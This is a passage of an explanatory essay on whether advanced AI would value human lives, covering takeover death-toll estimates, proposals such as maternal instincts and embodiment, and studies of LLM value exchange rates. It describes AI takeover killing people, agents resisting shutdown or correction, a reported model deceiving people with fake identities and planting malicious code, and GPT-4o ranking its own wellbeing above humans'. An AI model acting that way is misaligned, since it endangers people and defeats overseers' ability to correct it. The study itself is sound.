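In a 2023 comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt roughly estimated that if misaligned AI systems took over, there was a 50% chance that they would kill more than 99% of people, and about a one in three chance that they would kill everyone. He later edited the comment to say that he thought mass death notably less likely, with perhaps a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would.

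In his 2025 post, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates that there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because someone else with power, such as aliens it later met, would reward it for doing so. He puts the chance that such a motive would be too weak to prevent industrial expansion from killing most people at about 20%. This leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is strong enough.

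The motive could fail if the AI was too impatient to accept a month's delay, or if it was racing against other AI systems. The AI might also never get round to acting on the motive. Greenblatt remarks that people and organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. This weakens Christiano's comparison with human spending, because being willing to pay $100 for something doesn't mean anybody will organise it.

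A slight motive also wouldn't do much to protect people during the takeover itself. An AI still fighting for control might improve its chances by several percentage points by killing its opponents, and a preference worth a billionth of its resources wouldn't stop it. Greenblatt accounts separately for this and for AI systems that actively want people dead. Altogether, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected death toll is about half of humanity (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

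In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin argued that these intermediate outcomes are unlikely. For an AI to kill billions as a side effect and spare the rest, it would need what he calls a "Goldilocks-level" preference. It would have to be strong enough to make the AI disarm people without killing them, which is probably harder, but too weak to stop the AI from killing billions as a side effect. Levin also expects people to fight back once they see the oceans about to boil. Either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat.

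Levin compares the possible death tolls from AI with those of airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers but mild enough to spare the others. Levin puts the overall chance of extinction, or of a small remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions, at 29%. He gives an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. His figures imply that about 89% of people would die if AI took over.

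Levin's point about resistance is strongest for an AI that gains power gradually. Greenblatt defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power, and resistance might not threaten such systems by the time they were heating the oceans. The comparison with airliners is also selective, because other disasters often kill an intermediate share of people, as the Black Death did when it killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population. But Levin is right that a preference can be strong enough to affect one decision and too weak to affect the next, and a single figure for how much an AI cares about people doesn't show this.

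### Survival and a good future

The dispute comes partly from different standards of success. Soares told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But if the AI replaced us with an improved imitation, he would still say it had killed us. He had not thought much about whether people might get a small future on a spare asteroid, because this mattered little to him compared with losing the rest of the universe.

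Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that telling people everyone would die, when that isn't nearly certain, could frighten them into supporting a cause for the wrong reason. He compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares accepted that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system. But he thought confinement unlikely, and said that all the plausible futures he could see involved something he would squarely call death.

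The remaining disagreement about what would happen is real but smaller than it first appears. If an AI ruined the Earth, kept eight billion people in comfortable shelters and took everything else, Greenblatt would count no deaths, whereas Soares would say the future had been ruined. But Greenblatt also says survivors of a takeover would have lost control of their future, which would probably be much worse as a result. Christiano says he cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, and that a 10% chance of billions of deaths would be as unacceptable to him as a 90% chance.

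By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, a slight concern for humans would be nowhere near enough if it only gave a few people a small habitat, or "terrarium", even if they lived long and happy lives there. They think this would waste a universe that people could have filled with life. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that they would welcome strange new minds as well as humans, and that fixing civilisation permanently to the values of the twenty-first century would be dystopian. They worry that a superintelligence wouldn't want other flourishing minds either.

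A protected habitat for humans might not last. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, published in 2025 by the LessWrong writer Raemon, starts from the hopeful assumption that the first superintelligent systems are fairly nice and agree to protect the Earth. Because software can copy and modify itself quickly, AI systems might go through hundreds or thousands of years' worth of change within a year. Those that seized the most resources would leave the most descendants, and after enough generations the survivors might no longer care about people. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, unless AI systems that still cared about them agreed early enough on how to prevent it.

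Giving away a tiny share of its resources would hardly put a group of AI systems at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two groups double their resources every month, and one of them gives away a billionth of what it has each time. After a century, or 1,200 doublings, it would have only about a millionth less than its rival. Its concern for people could still disappear as the systems were copied and modified. Or the rival could run out of unclaimed matter elsewhere and try to take the Earth. Defending the planet might then require far more than a billionth of the generous group's resources, and a slight preference for humans might not be enough to make it commit them.

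## Proposals for making machines care about people

Some researchers have proposed ways to give machines a concern for people that is stronger and more lasting than a slight preference. These include giving them bodies that can die, giving them something like a mother's instinct, making them care for everything that can feel, and training them on a written description of a good character.

### Bodies that can die

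Engineers usually keep AI systems out of physical danger. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* that a machine exposed to danger could learn to look after itself and, eventually, others. Their group includes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who traces feelings to the way a body regulates itself.

The proposal sets two conditions for having a body, both named after terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Under "being-in-the-world", everything the agent uses to sense, decide and act is part of the world, so events in the world can change any of it. A robot's camera can get scratched, and its motors can wear out. Under "being-towards-death", the agent must spend energy to avoid drifting into a state where it can't do anything and which it can never leave. In most training simulations, by contrast,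 an agent that "dies" starts again in the next round.

An agent in this position needs homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions such as temperature or energy within the limits needed to go on existing. It also does better with plenty of options, because it can't foresee everything it will need. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure its options by its empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin and colleagues formalised in 2005. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of action can carry about what it will later observe:

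*E* = max Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*o*|*a*) log₂[*p*(*o*|*a*) / *p*(*o*)].

The sum covers every action *a* and later observation *o*, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities *p*(*a*) to the actions. A robot that can drive to any of four rooms, and can tell which one it is in, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If a broken motor leaves only two rooms within reach, it has 1 bit. If its controls also send it to the wrong room one time in ten, it has about 0.53 bits. Once its battery is dead, every command leads to the same observation, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high will therefore try to avoid dying, even if no one has told it to.

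Christov-Moore and colleagues give reasons why such an agent might go on to protect others. In the long run, its prospects depend on other agents that it can influence but not fully control, so their welfare affects its own. Because it can't live forever, it can further its goals beyond its own lifetime only by helping those who will outlive it. It also needs its surroundings to stay intact. And if it has learned from experience that some damage is permanent, it should be wary of drastic actions.

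Most of these proposals give a machine reason to look after others only while they are useful, like Butler's reason for expecting kindness from machines. Wariness about permanent damage has the same weakness, since the agent is protecting its own options. Killing everyone in a distant town is permanent, but it might not remove any of those options.

Machines and people also need different surroundings. Computers run best in cool, dry air and don't need oxygen, which corrodes metal. A machine could take good care of the environment it depended on and still let the air become unbreathable for people.

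Empowerment is an awkward goal to give a machine that is supposed to be safe. Bostrom and Omohundro worried that AI systems would seek power as a means to other ends, whereas this proposal makes it an end in itself. Switching the agent off would reduce its empowerment to zero, so the agent has a reason to stop anyone who can do so. In the revised version of their paper, Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine motivated to persist might resist shutdown. They answer that a system able to reshape the world without any stake in it may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because its priorities overlap with ours. But overlapping priorities can also cause conflict, as when two people need the same seat in a lifeboat.

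Software with a backup isn't mortal in the way an animal is, so in practice engineers would also have to prevent a machine from copying itself, however capable it became.

### Agents that share each other's hunger

The revised paper draws on simulations by Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. They based the simplest on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the Possessor, controls the food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each has either high or low energy. At each step, the Possessor eats the food or passes it to the Partner. Whoever gets the food has high energy. If the other agent's energy is high, it has a one in ten chance of dropping to low. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

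The Possessor learned by trial and error, and its reward was any reduction in its "drive", a number that was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3 when it was low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions. The basic Possessor had only its own drive. Another could also see the Partner's energy level, which they call cognitive empathy. A third couldn't see it, but had half of the Partner's drive added to its own:

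*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner).

They call this affective empathy. The last version had both.

Only the two versions with the added term learned to share. The others rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the Partner's hunger, so their Partners soon starved. The version that could see the hunger but lacked the term is a clear example of a system that models another's needs without valuing them. The Possessor with the added term but no view of the Partner passed food indiscriminately. The one with both was more likely to pass food when the Partner was hungry.

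Suppose the Possessor has high energy, the Partner is hungry, and *w* is the weight on the Partner's drive. If the Possessor eats the food, the Partner stays hungry, which adds *w* times the drive of a hungry agent. If the Possessor passes the food, the Partner is fed, but the Possessor has a one in ten chance of going hungry itself. If we look only one step ahead, passing is better whenever *w* is above 0.1. Yoshida and Man set *w* at 0.5.

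The same pattern appeared when the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to the other. In a harder version of this task, it couldn't read the Partner's energy directly and saw only an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on the energy level. It learned to interpret its own expressions, then applied this to the Partner's. The pair survived for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps when the Possessor could read the Partner and shared its drive, and about 350 when it could read the Partner but didn't share its drive. An agent that starts at the ideal energy level and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the Partner in the second case was getting almost no food.

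In a larger simulation, both agents could move around a field, and either might have an accident that left it unable to move. With the added term, an agent sometimes fetched food for its injured companion and got it moving again.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the one Christov-Moore and colleagues want. Every agent in the simulations was vulnerable, including those that let their Partners starve, so vulnerability alone didn't produce concern for others. The concern came from the extra term, which the researchers wrote in by hand. That term serves the same purpose as the weight the fond builder put on the ants, and a system doesn't need a body to have such a weight.

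Reading expressions is also harder outside the simulation. The two simulated agents produced expressions in the same way, so each could use itself as a guide to the other. A robot can't learn what a frown means from its own signs of a low battery. And if its drive depends on how people look, it can lower the drive by making them look better without helping them, perhaps with a sedative. This problem didn't arise in the simulation because the agents could do nothing to the Partner except feed it.

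### Machines as mothers

In August 2025, at Ai4, an AI conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI. *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* (Egan, 2025) reports him saying that companies' attempts to keep AI systems submissive would fail, because the systems would be much smarter than people. He expected any intelligent agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He chose maternal instincts because the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts into AI.

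Hinton has repeated the idea many times since. At a 2026 conference in Toronto, BetaKit reports, he called it "the best I can do here, so far" and added that only caring AI systems would be able to protect people from rogue ones. When he returned to Ai4 in August 2026, he said that we have to make AI systems "care about us more than they care about themselves", and that we might manage it because we are still in control (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). This would require the weight an AI system gives people, relative to itself, to be above 1, while Yoshida and Man's Possessor gave its Partner a relative weight (*w*) of one half.

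A mother is an encouraging example because her concern doesn't depend on what the baby can do for her. But she is a special case, because a baby has at most very little control over its mother. Its cry makes her get up at night, but the baby doesn't choose its own food or where the family lives, and an adult might want more control, however well loved. A mother's concern is also usually partial. She may do a great deal for her own child at the expense of somebody else's, so developers would have to make sure that the machine regarded every human as its child.

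The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN the day after Hinton's 2025 speech that his proposal was "the wrong way to frame it". She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity or choose to do so. When the two shared a stage a year later, she described AI as a rapidly evolving tool and asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge regarding AI*). Li's objection to being mothered is strong if people still have a choice, but it doesn't answer Hinton's worry that they won't, because AI that is cleverer than its users may not remain a tool.

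*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) develops the worry about dependence. Russell has warned that people who leave their work to machines could lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation. Rousse, who is also one of Christov-Moore's co-authors, thinks they could lose something more basic, the ability to find things worth caring about, which takes practice. Someone who has a machine write to a bereaved friend may send a better letter, but won't have spent an hour working out what the friend means to them. The writer Brian Christian has similarly warned that powerful AI might spoil people and make them passive.

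Good parents try to raise a child who can manage without them, and Rousse thinks AI should support people's own abilities in the same way. Hinton seems to agree, since he wrote on one of his Toronto slides that AI should want humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential". A mother can step back as her child catches up with her, but humans would probably never catch up with a superintelligence, so it would have to keep deciding how much to let them do for themselves, even when they would do it badly.

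Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, LeCun wants to wire AI systems so that they can act only to achieve the goals we give them, within guardrails. These would include empathy, subservience to humans, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. The two men agree less than LeCun suggests, because he would keep the subservience that Hinton thinks is bound to fail. Simple rules also miss situations that the people writing them didn't think of. For example, a robot that obeyed the knife rule could still put the knife down within reach of a toddler.

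### Whether a mother would keep her instinct

A superintelligence might be able to rewrite itself and delete any instinct that got in its way. Hinton addressed this in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. He said that a mother whose child is crying may long for sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the child would suffer (ABC Color reports the talk in Spanish).

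Häggström made the same argument using the example of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. If the argument is right, it applies to every final goal, including a faulty one. An AI that had learned to care about something slightly different from people would protect that goal just as firmly and resist anyone who tried to correct it. Developers would have to get the instinct right before the system could defend it.

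In November 2025 somebody asked Hinton whether work on the idea had begun, and he answered, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes the exchange and describes a very small-scale attempt. Balogh proposes that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. A "child" network acts in a simulated world where people get thirsty. It can earn a reward by doing a task of its own, which Balogh compares to playing a video game, or it can bring somebody water within two steps. A "mother" network checks the child's proposed actions, stops the harmful ones, trains the child to reproduce its judgements, and is then removed.

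The water is sometimes poisoned. If it is, and a request has two steps left, the child could hand over the poisoned water, play its game for another step, or replace the water. Playing does no immediate harm, but it leaves too little time to replace the water and deliver it. The child's measure of acceptability therefore has to account for what will still be possible after each action. It scores poisoning at 0, playing at 0.2 and replacing the water at 1. The child may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring ones if none reaches that level.

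Balogh uses a veto because a penalty can be outweighed. Suppose ignoring a thirsty person brings a penalty of 10. A child whose game is worth 5 will stop to help, but one whose game is worth 50 will go on playing. Under the veto, playing isn't an option, however much the game is worth. In tests where the child's later learning had to preserve its judgements about harm, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes and produced no harmful speech in 270 episodes of a separate task.

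Balogh also proves that if a network's objective and inputs don't depend on what happens to the other person, it will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes we label as harmful. So, at least in this setting, concern for others has to come from outside the network's own objective.

When Balogh trained the mother only on what the child was currently doing, her judgements looked almost perfect, with an error of about a millionth. Across every combination of situation and action, the error was between 13% and 27%, because she had never learned to judge things the child hadn't tried. Training her on those as well solved the problem, but only because the world was small enough to list them all.

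The guarantees cover a world with 27 kinds of situation, and they require that the child has a correct model of what its actions lead to and that nothing can tamper with the veto. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto, which is what Hinton's argument is about. The child still attempts forbidden actions and the veto blocks them, so the child is a better model of LeCun's guardrails than of a mother.

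### Care for everything that can feel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, favours building an AI that cares about all sentient life rather than humans alone. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that this may be easier, because the AI will itself be sentient. He thinks people feel empathy for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, which is most efficient. An AI might do the same and come to feel for other beings as a by-product.

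Making AI care about sentient beings would avoid some of the problems with defining "human". An uploaded mind would count if it could suffer, and a dish of cultured cells would not. But developers would have to define sentience instead, and researchers disagree about which systems have it. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) reports that Hinton thinks some existing AI systems may be conscious, while Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* in October 2026 that none are. Sutskever expects AI systems to sympathise with us mainly because they will be sentient too, and that reason would not hold if future systems aren't sentient.

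An AI that uses the same circuits to model itself and people won't necessarily sympathise with them. A poker player may work out that an opponent is afraid by imagining being in their position, then raise the bet to exploit that fear. Sutskever concedes that human empathy for animals may not be strong enough, and the number of animals in factory farms suggests he is right. Using oneself as a model also leads to mistakes when the other being is different. An AI that could be paused for a year and restarted without harm might assume that a person wouldn't much mind being paused either.

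The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised a different problem, which was that there could one day be trillions or quadrillions of AI systems, making humans a tiny minority of sentient beings. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best, but he wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also thought it would help if someone could limit the power of the strongest systems.

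How bad this would be for people depends on how the AI adds up everyone's interests. If eight billion people shared the world with a quadrillion AI systems, people would make up 8 millionths of the population. An AI that divided the Sun's output equally among all of them would give humans about 18,000 times as much energy as the sunlight that now falls on the Earth. People could live very well on that. They would fare much worse under the utilitarian AI described earlier, which would replace them with more efficient digital minds. They would also fare badly in a democracy where each person and each AI system had one vote, because the AI systems would outvote them whenever they agreed with each other.

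Sutskever himself said that if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued even something as sensible as care for sentient life, "we might not like the results". He expects things to go well for quite some time if the first few very powerful systems care about sentient life. For the long run, he suggested that people might become part AI through some kind of brain implant, a solution he said he didn't like.

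Sutskever also finds it mysterious that evolution made people care about something as abstract as their standing with others. It is easy to see how genes could make an animal want food that smells good, since they only have to connect a smell to a reward. But no sense organ detects social standing, so the brain has to work it out from many clues. Sutskever considered whether genes might attach the reward to a particular place in the brain where such thoughts occur, but he rejected this because some children who lose half of their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half. If he is right that nobody knows how evolution did it, engineers can't simply copy the method.

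### Narrowing the gap between self and other

Researchers have tried to train language models directly to have the kind of overlap that Sutskever describes. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) explains the method. The researchers run a language model on a sentence about itself and then on a similar sentence about someone else, recording the numbers the network produces internally each time. They then adjust the weights to reduce the difference between the two sets of numbers, and repeat this with many pairs of sentences. Training three models five times each took about 65 minutes.

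Suppose the network represents itself by the numbers 0.2 and 0.9, and a person by 0.6 and 0.1. The differences are 0.4 and 0.8, and the average of their squares is 0.4. Training pushes this average towards zero.

The researchers tested each model on 250 examples of a written scenario that gives it an opportunity to deceive someone. They reasoned that deceiving a person requires keeping track of the difference between what you know and what they know, so a model that represents its own knowledge and the other person's more alike should be less able to deceive. Honesty of this kind would be useful, but it falls short of concern for people, because a system can tell the truth to people whose welfare it gives no weight.

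A network can make its representations of itself and of other people more alike by changing either one. If it gives its own interests no weight, representing other people as it represents itself won't make it care about them. Sutskever's proposal therefore needs a sentient machine, or at least one that values itself, but a machine that values itself brings back the risk that it will resist being switched off.

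Complete overlap between self and other would also be a mistake. A nurse has to feel for a patient while remembering that the patient is the one who is ill. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, the best Possessor detected which agent was low on energy and fed that agent. A Possessor that couldn't distinguish its own low energy from its Partner's would often have fed the wrong agent.

### A character set down in writing

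AI companies already describe the character they want in a document and train the model to have it. Anthropic published one such document, "Claude's Constitution", in 2023. In one common form of the training, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft by the document's standards and rewrites it. Developers then adjust the weights so that the model gives answers like the rewritten ones from the start. The document can ask for concern for people in ordinary words rather than as a formula.

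Training on a document that describes a kind character suits LLMs because they can already imitate how thousands of different characters talk and behave. The training only has to make the model behave consistently like one of the kind ones, without teaching it what kindness is.

The same procedure can produce other characters equally well. *Open Character Training* (2025) studied it with personas including a "loving" one, a "flourishing" one and a deliberately misaligned one. So the outcome depends on who writes the document, and a company that wanted a ruthless sales assistant could use the same tools.

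A document can't cover every situation, so it matters how well the training carries over to new ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives some evidence about this from an attempt to train a different trait, caution about gambles. This was partly because cautious AI systems might be more willing to make deals with people, since an AI that dislikes risk could prefer a modest but certain reward to a small chance of taking over.

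The paper recommends describing who the model is, with statements such as "I am risk-averse", instead of giving it rules such as "Whenever X, I do Y". It cites several other studies from 2026 in which models handled new situations better when given explanations of values than when given rules or examples. This may be because a model treats each statement as evidence about which character it is supposed to be. Suppose it starts out assigning equal probability to two characters, a kind adviser and a clerk following company policy. Both might say "Whenever a user mentions chest pain, I tell them to call a doctor", so that sentence leaves the odds even. If a kind adviser is four times as likely as the clerk to say "I don't want anyone to get hurt", that sentence raises the probability of the kind adviser to 80%. The model can then work out what a kind adviser would say to someone with a swollen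 leg.

But some bad characters also talk like this. A con man tells his victims that he cares about them, probably more often than their friends do. Statements of concern can't distinguish him from a kind adviser, so the training also has to include situations in which the two would act differently, most importantly those in which nobody would find out.

The results on caution were also uneven. Google's open model Gemma improved only after training on more than about 2 million tokens, or fragments of words, and the effect on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, was weaker. A developer who tried a small amount of this training might conclude that it didn't work, and success with one model wouldn't guarantee success with another.

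Training of this kind hasn't prevented serious misbehaviour either. Egan reports that in August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. Anthropic had written down how its model should treat people and trained it accordingly, but still couldn't rely on it to treat them that way in the middle of a difficult task. The model might have behaved even worse without that training. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told CNN that such models are "amoral", not evil, and are just trying to complete their goals.

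Sutskever suspects that human values are hard to teach to an AI because it generalises unreliably, and he asks what would happen if machines generalised as well as people do. If he is right, better learning methods might do more than better wording to make a model follow a written constitution. They would help the model extend its concern to people and problems that its training never covered. They would be just as effective at extending anything else it had learned, such as a habit of telling its graders what they wanted to hear.

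## What current models show about how they value humans

Researchers can estimate how much weight an LLM gives to human lives from the choices it makes, even though nobody programs that weight in directly. The tests so far range from asking a model which of two outcomes is better to giving it a simulated job in which somebody gets hurt. A model that looks considerate in one test may not in another.

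### From choices to exchange rates

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 LLMs which of two outcomes they would prefer, and let them answer only "A" or "B". One question asked them to choose between saving OpenAI's model weights from permanent deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness. The main list had 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike.

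A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked each question 20 times, ten in each order. The order matters because an LLM with no clear preference often picks the same letter, whichever option it labels. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. When they changed the sum to $1,000 or $10,000, it chose the same option in both orders. Averaging over both orders counts this habit as a 50% preference for each option.

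They then assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P* = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable comes out below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones.

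The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked the models about 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs with similar utilities, and tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had held back. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92% of its preferences, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o's answers therefore come close to following a single ranking.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied how many of each kind an outcome involved and fitted a curve for each group *X*:

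*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Here *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* can differ between groups. Suppose the utility of saving *N* people is 2 ln *N* + 3 for one group and 2 ln *N* + 1 for another. Saving one person from the first group has a utility of 3. Saving *M* people from the second group has the same utility when 2 ln *M* + 1 = 3, so *M* is about 2.7. The exchange rate is one person from the first group for about 2.7 from the second.

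If a model were indifferent to a group, *a* would be zero, because saving more of them would make no difference. A very small *a* also makes the exchange rates unreliable. When two groups have the same *a*, the rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference between their *b*s divided by *a*. With a difference of 0.2, the rate is 1.1 if *a* is 2 but 7.4 if *a* is 0.1. A slight difference in its answers can therefore make a model that hardly distinguishes between saving ten people and a thousand appear to value some people seven times as much as others.

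### What GPT-4o's choices imply

By this method, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States to save one in Japan. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above American ones. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

Mazeika and colleagues also compared how much GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of particular individuals, measured in years of healthy life. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It ranked other AI agents below the middle-class American but above Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin. Mazeika and colleagues mention that some exchange rates also favoured AI systems over animals.

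These results should worry anyone who wants an AI to treat people equally, but they aren't evidence of indifference. A model that would trade ten Americans for one Japanese person still gives positive weight to all eleven. The comparison with GPT-4o's own wellbeing is closer to what people fear from AI, since a system that valued itself above its users might resist them. But GPT-4o was choosing between written descriptions and had nothing to gain or lose.

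The questions also omit details that the model has to fill in. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that assumed cancer had already been cured would place little value on news of a cure. Similarly, a model might assume that "lives saved" refers to a famine in one country and a road safety campaign in another. Its ranking would then reflect those assumptions as well as its preferences about whose lives to save.

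One of the researchers later reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering. A system that made real decisions about lives would probably reason first, so the original figures may describe its immediate answers better than the decisions it would make after reasoning.

### Whether the weights hold steady

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial features of the questions were producing the results. They translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the labels on the options and put the questions after long extracts from software engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed.

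In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the method more substantially by giving the models writing tasks. They used 50 outcomes and tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made its choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

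The broad ranking changed little between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical rankings). But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Rankings of human lives in different regions were among the less stable. Qwen's correlation for these fell to 0.42 in the worst case, although Claude's never fell below 0.96. Claude's rankings of animals were less consistent, with a lowest correlation of 0.70.

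How Claude weighed people against AI changed with the context. In school essays, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video blogs and for none in the other contexts. The model may have been predicting what a student would write. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects, though the difference would matter little to someone whose life depended on the choice.

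They also measured how much exchange rates varied across the five contexts. They set the utility of "no change" at zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. For human lives against money, it was about 1.9 times. These are ratios of utilities rather than numbers of lives, so they aren't directly comparable to GPT-4o's ten-to-one ratio. But they make it hard to believe that a model places one fixed monetary value on a life.

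Some instability is unrelated to context. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models chose between investments coherently with respect to their economic content, but often weighted identical investments differently when the researchers changed a label or position.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, raise the deeper objection that a utility function may fit the choices a model has made without showing that it has values that carry over to new ones. Suppose a model would rather cure someone's painful illness than receive a car. It should still choose the cure if the illness is also fatal. Ajayi and colleagues wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement, ordered from least to most worth choosing. They had the model choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each, and checked whether it chose the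 ladder's statement at least as often after each step up.

Across 16 model set-ups, an average of only 59.5% of the ladders' curves rose without a dip. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share, at 80.1%, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning had 41.3%. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time.

This test is strict because a single dip in the six steps counts as a failure. If a model had an independent 8% chance of a reversal at each step, only about 61% of its curves would pass. Other measures used by Ajayi and colleagues confirm that the models respond to how much is at stake, but their responses aren't reliable enough to support precise exchange rates.

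The models were most coherent about "life and species", where 68% of the curves passed without reasoning and 89% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored 100% in this category. For personal freedom, the overall figures were 38% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training texts are more consistent about life than about freedom or religion. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the ten-to-one figure than against the simpler idea that these models prefer people to live.

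### Model values beside human ones

Even a model with steady values might have very unusual ones. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 LLMs and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international poll. They converted both sets of answers into scores on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad values, which include benevolence, security, power and stimulation.

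The advanced models formed a tight cluster outside the human range. The two most different national groups were 0.484 apart on the researchers' measure of distance, and most models were farther than that from even the closest group. The models were nearest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. About a tenth of the people surveyed were of this type.

Many models also varied less in their answers than any country's population did. This is not very surprising, because asking one model repeatedly is more like surveying one person many times than surveying a nation. Models from rival companies gave very similar answers, which is more revealing.

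Being outside the human range isn't necessarily bad, since a model that never endorsed cruelty would also be unlike every human population. The ten scores also don't measure how much weight a model gives to human life. Someone who prefers excitement to tradition may be just as unwilling to hurt people as someone with the opposite preference.

*Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) compared how 75 LLMs and 376 people ranked six qualities of an ideal AI, including performance, ethics and agency. Most models ranked the qualities in roughly the same order as people did, although some exaggerated the gaps between them. Both groups gave agency a low priority. Lau and colleagues warn that a model's description of a good AI may not match how the model behaves.

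In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 5,728 dilemmas posted on Reddit to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their advice, all three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. Someone deciding whether to leave a small town might hear more about their own fulfilment than about the friends they would leave behind. This could change many lives if millions of people took the advice. But it doesn't show that the models place a low value on humans, because the person whose growth they favour is also human.

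### When people are in the way

LLMs can put people at a disadvantage without expressing any view about them. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in *AI–AI Bias* that LLMs tended to favour text written by LLMs. The models chose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by an LLM. They picked the one described by an LLM more often than human judges did.

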